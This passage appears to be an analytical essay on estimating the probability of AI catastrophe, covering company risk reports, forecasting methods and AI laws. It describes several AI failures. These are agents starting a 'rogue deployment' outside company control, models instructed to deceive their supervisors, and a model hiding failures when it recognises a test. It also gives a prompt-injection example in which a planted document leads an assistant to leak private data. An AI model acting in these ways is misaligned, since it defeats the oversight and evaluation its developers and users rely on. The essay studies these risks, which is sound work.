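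| Mythos Preview report | 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced that month |
| August report | 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July | Model 2, in heavy use by staff |

Outside reviews came even later. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 report in March, after Anthropic had revised the report. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after the date the report covered. The report's ratings did not apply to another model, Opus 5, because Anthropic had released it after that date.

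Some of these dangers also have to be assessed earlier than the release to customers, because a model could sabotage safety research or corrupt training data as soon as Anthropic's staff start using it. Anthropic therefore held a short review before Model 2 went into general use inside the company, and first tried the model in places with better controls. Such an early review relies mostly on evidence from unfinished versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomed the review but thought the most thorough assessment should happen at this stage, since internal use may be the greatest danger.

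A worse rating would not automatically stop a release either. Critics complain that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds between the February and August reports. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which is a form of the problem Koessler and colleagues warned about.

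### What other AI developers do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their policies mainly on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a capability "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. When a model reaches a level, the company has to consider whether its safeguards are good enough. Neither framework requires the company to estimate the overall probability of a catastrophe.

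Testing for a capability is easier than estimating a risk, and companies can do it before release. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its launch in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. But a capability threshold leaves out how likely anyone, or the model itself, is to use the capability, and how much harm would get past the safeguards. Anthropic's formula, which is stated only in words, includes both.

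METR tried to compare developers directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or control. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment.

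Anthropic had rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low" that same February. Both findings can be true, because a small rogue deployment might do little damage before someone shut it down.

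## Proposals to put a number on AI catastrophe

Anthropic describes the risk from its models in words such as "low", but some researchers want AI companies to give a percentage. In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI, meaning one that surpasses humans in general. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark had earlier worked with Bostrom on the risk from colliders.

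### The Compton constant

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, proposed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calling this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton. They misreport his limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb as an estimate of less than 3 in 100,000. The word "constant" is misleading, because the probability would depend on which AI a company built and which safeguards it used.

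Tegmark told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The figure seems to come from the same study, which estimated how often weaker AI models could keep stronger ones under control in simplified games. At one particular gap in ability, the estimated failure rate ranged from about 48% to 91%, depending on the game. To read 90% as a forecast, you would have to assume that:

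- the gap between a real superintelligence and its supervisors would be about that large
- supervising it would resemble the games with the highest failure rates
- models that researchers have told to deceive behave like models that deceive for their own reasons
- no other safeguard would work if supervision failed.

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their games were simplified and that they had instructed the models to deceive. They wanted others to repeat the work in more realistic settings before using it to estimate the constant. The 90% figure comes from these games, so it provides little evidence about the real probability.

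The Compton constant also covers only one occasion on which control could fail. If the chance of losing control is 10% each time, and a failure is permanent, humans are more likely than not to have lost control after seven occasions. At 1%, it takes 69 occasions. A company would have to report how often it expected to take the risk, as well as how large the risk was each time.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

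In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues tried to break the problem into smaller parts, as Rasmussen's team had done for reactors. Reactor analysts could look up how often pumps and valves failed, but an AI model has no comparable parts and may find ways to cause harm that nobody anticipated. The framework therefore starts from what a model can do and uses wide probability ranges where a reactor study would use more exact figures.

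Assessors begin by listing hazards under four headings: what the model can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. They take one entry at a time and imagine it at the highest level the model could plausibly reach, with everything else unchanged. For cybersecurity knowledge, they would ask what new kinds of harm become possible if the model knows as much as it plausibly could. They consider harm from both incompetence and competence, since a model can be excellent at planning and bad at noticing side effects. In more thorough assessments, they also examine pairs of entries, because cybersecurity knowledge is more dangerous in a model with privileged access to a computer network.

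They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards with event trees and backwards with fault trees. For example, an attacker might plant a document containing hidden instructions where a company's AI assistant will store it. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Some pathways lead to harm far outside the computer system. For instance, if many hospitals rely on similar models, the same bias could affect patients in all of them.

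Next, the assessors choose one of six severity bands, which range from marginal harm to global catastrophe and are based on deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. They also choose one of nine likelihood bands for a period set in advance. The highest band covers probabilities from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. To choose a likelihood band, they can multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to harm. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 2% chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and a 1% chance that the misuse causes serious harm. The chance of serious harm is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

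A table converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a spreadsheet collects the levels in a report card. If several scenarios fall under the same heading, the card shows only the highest level. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate.

Taking the highest level keeps an alarming scenario from being averaged away, but it ignores how risks add up. Twenty independent scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening have a combined chance of about 2%, but the card would show the same level as for a single scenario. Always using the highest estimate raises the result instead, so the final level is neither a best estimate nor an upper bound. When Wisakanto and colleagues described the spreadsheet, it was an early version in its first user tests, and nobody had yet shown that two teams assessing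 the same model would reach similar results.

### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

The French non-profit SaferAI has produced actual numbers for a narrower problem, how much AI helps cybercriminals. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

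They first estimated the inputs for a world with little or no use of AI, using past cases and records of cyberattacks. They then asked how the inputs would change if criminals had an AI model that scored at a given level on two standard tests of hacking ability. These invented numbers show how the calculation works:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
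| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | About $65 million |

No input rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples. Errors in the inputs multiply in the same way, as they did in the assessment of the Kansas laboratory.

For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They gave ranges, and a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible results. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about the effects of AI models that could solve harder test problems, which are the models a developer most needs to assess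 before release.

The researchers had AI models play the part of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The models' probabilities closely matched those of the human experts, but the models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, and their estimates were more confident. One human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine cases, the results suggested that the best AI of the time had raised the expected damage, but Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate, because attacks happen every day and leave records that analysts can later compare with the predictions. Analysts estimating the chance of an AI takeover have no such records.

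### Forecasting failures too rare for tests

A developer can measure how often its model gives harmful answers, but users will send far more queries than it can test. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10 million queries. The failure has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, yet the developer should expect about 100 failures in a billion queries. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tests without a failure are good evidence only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow almost 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

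In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict these failures. AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, which gave them some information about a query even if its first answer was harmless.

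Much of the danger comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to get a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n exceeds, roughly the highest to expect among n queries. The researchers found that −log Q(n) shrinks by about the same fraction each time n grows tenfold. They estimated that fraction from the ten worst test queries and used it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

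Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer, even though no query in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

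Jones and colleagues checked their method on questions about making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is impressive for failures that had not yet happened, but they tested the method only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Predicting a billion uses from 1,000 tests would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

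Most of their experiments also used a convenient stand-in for harm, such as the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) judged whole answers instead. The most likely answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

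Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe version of each model that produced harmful answers more often. To correct for the difference, they counted a harmful answer as one-thousandth of a failure if the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give it. This gave similar estimates with one-twentieth to one-tenth as many samples. But they also found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a measurement for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

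### When a model behaves differently under test

A forecast from test queries assumes that those queries resemble the ones the model will receive after release. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two sets differ. In practice, people who want to misuse a model will keep changing their wording until something works.

The forecast can be even less accurate if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. If a developer runs 10,000 tests, the model will recognise all but about 100 of them, and there is a 90% chance that the developer will see no failures. The model would still fail about a million times in a billion uses. If the developer ran ten times as many tests, it would see about one failure and might conclude that the rate was 1 in 100,000, which is 100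 times too low.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that this kind of testing is circular, because developers can trust the results only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what they need to find out. Strictly speaking, he writes, that makes the tests useless. That conclusion is too strong, because developers can also study what happens inside a model and monitor how it behaves in real use. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to real use as well, which would reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests, but developers would have to release the model before they could collect that evidence.

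### Personal, expert and automated forecasts

The best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe do not come from any of these methods. They are degrees of belief, and people often compare them as if they all measured the same thing:

| Source | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Human extinction within the next few decades, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it | 25% |
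| Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic | AI "could kill all humans" | More than 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI causes a global catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| AIRO, an automated forecast | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Delphi study of 272 specialists | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, by 2030 | More than 10% for each of 18 kinds of AI risk |

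CBS News reported Hubinger's estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Most of the other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June 2026.

The definitions explain much of the gap between the panel and the Delphi study. Killing 10% of the world's population would mean about 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi study's example of a catastrophe. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. Someone could therefore accept both sets of figures. Even so, the specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were very pessimistic. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 85%. The specialists also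 thought that several of the risks would still have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after practical countermeasures.

Different definitions can't explain why Hubinger's figure is higher than the panel's. Any event that kills everyone also kills at least 10% of people, so extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe of that size. Someone who gives extinction more than a 10% chance this century therefore disagrees with a panel that gives the broader outcome 5%. Amodei would also disagree with the panel if he meant extinction, but his original remark was about things going very badly, which could include disasters that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship.

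AIRO, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026, the models' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also estimated how capable the best AI would be six months later. When each model assumed a result near the top of its own range, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high. An automated forecast can respond to new events much faster than a survey of experts.

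The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. This result is a reason to take AIRO seriously, but no benchmark can show whether a model is good at predicting the end of civilisation. The four models come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and were probably trained on many of the same texts, including published human forecasts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people working separately.

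Estimates based on historical comparisons have similar problems. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for past developments that might resemble the arrival of AI as capable as humans, such as the effects of human intelligence or the rise of corporations. The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which developments were chosen and how they were combined. NASA's analysts also had to decide which earlier rockets resembled the Shuttle, but there is no earlier AI as capable as humans to compare with.

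### Asking insurers for a price

Insurers regularly put prices on disasters that have rarely or never happened. The US government shares their losses from terrorism under a programme that requires them to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to estimate both the probability of an AI catastrophe and the damage it would do, which are both needed to estimate expected harm. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what might prevent them, and insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and damage of each. The two groups work independently so that the person who invents a vivid story doesn't also decide how probable it is. The method can produce a range of outcomes with a probability for each,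 but it can't cover a catastrophe that no one thinks of.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to make AI developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would lose its own money if it set its price too low, so it would have a better reason to estimate the risk accurately than an adviser whom the developer pays. Congress removed much of that incentive from nuclear power in 1957, when it capped total liability for an accident.

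Insurance prices are most useful for estimating the risk of disasters that an insurer could survive. If an insurer has $10 billion, an accident that costs $10 billion and one that costs $10 trillion would both bankrupt it, so the price reveals little about the risk of the larger one. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer might therefore offer a low price for a model with a small chance of killing everyone, provided that it was unlikely to cause smaller accidents. Insurance prices could help estimate the risk of AI-assisted fraud or power cuts, but they are a poor guide to the outcomes that worry Amodei and Hubinger.

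### What risk a company may impose

Even a reliable estimate would leave open how much risk a company may take with other people's lives. Häggström compares the release of a powerful AI model to a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and AI companies, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

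The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and gave his own as 2%. He argued that advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers, so stopping its development has risks too. Häggström says only that his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

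He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model had a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. Several companies release models every year, so even a limit that sounds strict could be reckless if it applied to each model. Aaronson's limit avoids this problem if it covers all AI development, but then somebody has to divide the 2% among competing companies.

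Häggström doubts that the medical rule of informed consent can settle how much AI risk is acceptable. If everyone on Earth had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without a veto some people would bear a risk they had refused. He would accept collective consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. No country has held such an election, so AI companies currently choose their own risk limits.

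### Do the numbers help?

Murray and colleagues give two good reasons for publishing numbers. The first is that numbers can show how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which tests of a model's abilities do not. The second is that numbers help experts find the source of a disagreement. If one expert expects twice as many attackers and another expects each attack to succeed twice as often, they may agree on the total while disagreeing about which safeguard would help. They may never discover that disagreement if they both just call the risk "moderate".

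The main argument against numbers is that people remember the figure and forget the assumptions behind it. News reports repeated Tegmark's 90% but left out the games that probably produced it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores", which could happen if a company or regulator got an acceptable score and stopped looking for other ways a disaster could occur. A number can also make a guess look like a measurement. Wide ranges reduce that danger, but a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 does little to help a company decide whether to release a model.

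The lack of settled methods that Cotra describes is a serious problem for Tegmark's proposal. Developers report how well their models do on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. It is also hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable. If Cotra is right, a company that followed Tegmark's advice today would mostly be reporting its staff's opinions.

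Those opinions are still worth publishing, but they are a weak basis for a safety standard. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence first, in enough detail that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and competing companies can copy methods that work. The rate of a particular failure, or the number of attacks a safeguard stops, is a good place to start because others can repeat the measurement.

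## What AI laws require companies to estimate

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires companies to give a numerical probability of catastrophe. The European Union's rules come closest. They call for developers of the most capable models to estimate how likely a disaster is, but a word such as "unlikely" is enough. California requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them decide what the assessments contain. New York will have almost the same rules from January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly audits in 2028.

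| | Must the company assess catastrophic risk before release? | Must it give a probability? | Who sees the result? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, but words are enough | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, by the company's own method | No | The public, in summary | Nobody outside has to |
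| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes, by the company's own method | No | The public, in summary | A new state office oversees compliance |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes, by the company's own method | No | The public, through similar disclosures | An independent auditor checks compliance every year |
| White House Accord | Voluntary monitoring during training and use | No | A committee of the company's board | An auditor the company hires |

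Under all of these rules, a company can release a model without the prior approval that reactor vendors, launch firms and aircraft makers need.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. This category is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so testing what a model can do is only part of the required assessment.

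The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, a group of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, wrote its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as the default and most straightforward way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

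A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each one, it must write scenarios, test the model, work out how the harm might happen, and then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The Code accepts quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative estimates. Its examples include a score of "moderate", the pair "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the requirement as a major advance on current practice, but describes it as a duty to quantify both probability and severity, which is stricter than the Code's text.

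At the next step, the company has to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Estimates in words make the overall risk hard to judge, and the Code doesn't explain how to combine them. Suppose a company rates all four dangers "unlikely". If that means a 1% chance of each, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 4%. If it means 10%, the chance is about 34%.

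It also doesn't set a risk threshold. Each company defines its own levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and explains why a model below a given level is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale. This is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's current policy, which no longer includes a promise to stop, but a company can still argue for a different limit if it finds its own inconvenient.

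Before putting a model on the market, the company writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report has to contain:

- the risk estimates and the reasons for them
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model did in each
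- any available reports from outside evaluators.

An argument like Anthropic's holds only while models are bad at hiding what they do, so stating what would make it fail is useful.

The company gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can promptly send a shorter version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The public may therefore be using the model before the office sees the complete risk estimate. A company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The public sees a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

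Outside evaluators must also test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions: if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Once a model is on the market, the company must give independent testers free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for what they publish, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, by comparison, could have vetoed METR's review of its August report, but METR was reviewing a company's internal argument, and the Code's protection covers tests of a model.

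The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 the Commission had held this power for only four months, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office will challenge a company that calls a risk "unlikely" without much evidence.

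### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

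The definition specifies how much harm counts but is vague about how likely that harm must be. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 51 people, a company could call that risk material or decide that it is too small to mention. The expected harm would be 0.051 deaths, about 500 times the limit on expected casualties for a commercial rocket launch. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds that cost $2 million each, the $2 billion total would not count.

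Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for much larger harms than California's law does, so a "low" rating in one of its risk reports doesn't cover every event the law covers.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under that framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so if a company's framework relies on tests of dangerous abilities, summaries of those tests are enough. If a company promised in its framework to estimate probabilities, the law would require it to do so until it changed the framework, and it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. The same rule applies when a company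 rewrites a threshold, as Anthropic did twice in 2026, if the change is material.

The law defines releasing a model as making it available to others. For models that only staff use, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are useful because some dangers begin with internal use. But they are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't compare them with what the company publishes.

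Nobody outside the company has to verify its assessment. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company called a risk "low" without ever defining the word, it would be difficult to prove that the company lied. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

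New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version that is close to SB 53 in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff may be more used to questioning a company's risk estimates than an emergency agency's staff. The Act doesn't require them to produce their own estimates.

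### Illinois and the shortage of auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require AI developers to pay for an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that some duties begin in January 2027, while large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

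*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a check on the company's compliance, which is a narrower task than checking its risk estimate. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework, reviewed the results before release and published the right summaries, even though the company badly underestimated the risk because its framework left out an important danger. A compliance audit is still worth having because it could catch mistakes like the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

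The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. California's legislators had a similar worry. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits only from 2030, to give the new profession time to grow, and the final law left them out. The objection has some force, since even METR is small. But few people will train as AI auditors until companies have to hire them, and Illinois gave companies about 18 months' notice.

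### The White House Accord

The federal government wants auditors much sooner but cannot require them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord saying that developers should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The accord covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and it asks companies to ensure that their models do not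 hack into systems in unintended ways, as several models had done that year. The companies promised these controls but did not commit to estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies accepted that month. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December and release several models before the auditor reports.

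The White House AI safety accord is voluntary, including its deadlines. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signers' statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. If a company copied a promise from the accord into its published framework, SB 53 would already require the company to keep it, at least until it revised the framework.

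A separate executive order from June 2026 set up a process for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, according to Newsday. Developers can decline to take part.

### What a share prospectus has to disclose

A company that sells shares to the public must also disclose risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document that contains a prospectus, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle a risk factor that amounted to "we might cause the end of civilization", and attempted a draft.

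American securities law requires a prospectus to describe the main things that make the investment risky, but not to give a probability for each. Anthropic could therefore warn investors in its 2026 prospectus that AI might cause a catastrophe without estimating how likely that was. But the US Supreme Court held in 1988 that whether a possible future event is important enough to disclose depends on both its probability and its magnitude, which is close to the idea of expected harm. Anthropic's lawyers therefore have to weigh the two, though they can keep their reasoning private.

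These warnings carry more legal weight than a blog post or an interview, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had until then done Anthropic little harm, and had even helped its brand. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid numbers. If it wrote "1%" and investors later found internal estimates of 10%, they would have a much stronger case than if it had written only that a catastrophe "could" happen. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies from such lawsuits, but not forecasts in an initial public offering.

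Describing a risk as low in a safety report makes a company look better to customers and regulators. In a prospectus, the company has a reason to list everything that could go wrong, because doing so helps protect it from lawsuits. A long list of warnings in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that managers expect any of them to come true.

Investors also need to know less than the public does, because shareholders, like insurers, can lose only a limited sum however large the disaster. Most of the people a global catastrophe would harm own no shares and have no claim under securities law.

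### Should the law require a number?

Tegmark and the researchers at SaferAI favour numerical estimates, and requiring them by law would make companies' estimates easier to compare. Under the EU's Code, one company may report a risk as "moderate" and another as "1–5%", and the AI Office has no common scale for comparing them.

Numerical estimates also make companies easier to hold accountable. If a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 before adding a safeguard and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, a regulator can ask for evidence that the safeguard reduces that chance by 90%. If the company rates the risk "low" both times, it hasn't claimed a specific reduction that the regulator could check.

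*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects to false precision, and Cotra finds that settled methods are missing. A legal duty to estimate would solve neither problem, and it might only make the staff's opinions look more official.

Koessler and colleagues worry that a limit tempts companies to lower their estimates. The same worry applies to published estimates, even without a limit. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and one honestly reports 1 in 100 while the other finds reasons to report 1 in 10,000. Customers and politicians will probably punish the honest one. Numbers are attractive because they are easy to compare, but that also makes this problem worse unless someone checks how each company got its figure.

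Checking an estimate can expose trade secrets. Legislators in California and the drafters of the EU's Code both accepted that companies need to protect some information, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October study. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the evidence than the estimate itself, since a range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" reveals almost nothing about how a model works. But an estimate is hard to trust without its evidence, so the European arrangement seems the more sensible compromise, because a regulator gets the full report and the public gets a summary. California also allows redactions, but a company must describe what kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years.

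The case for numerical estimates may be strongest for events that happen soon enough to test them. The EU's Code already calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. If a company gives ten such ranges with 80% confidence, about eight should contain the true date. If only four do, the AI Office would have a good reason to doubt the company's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.
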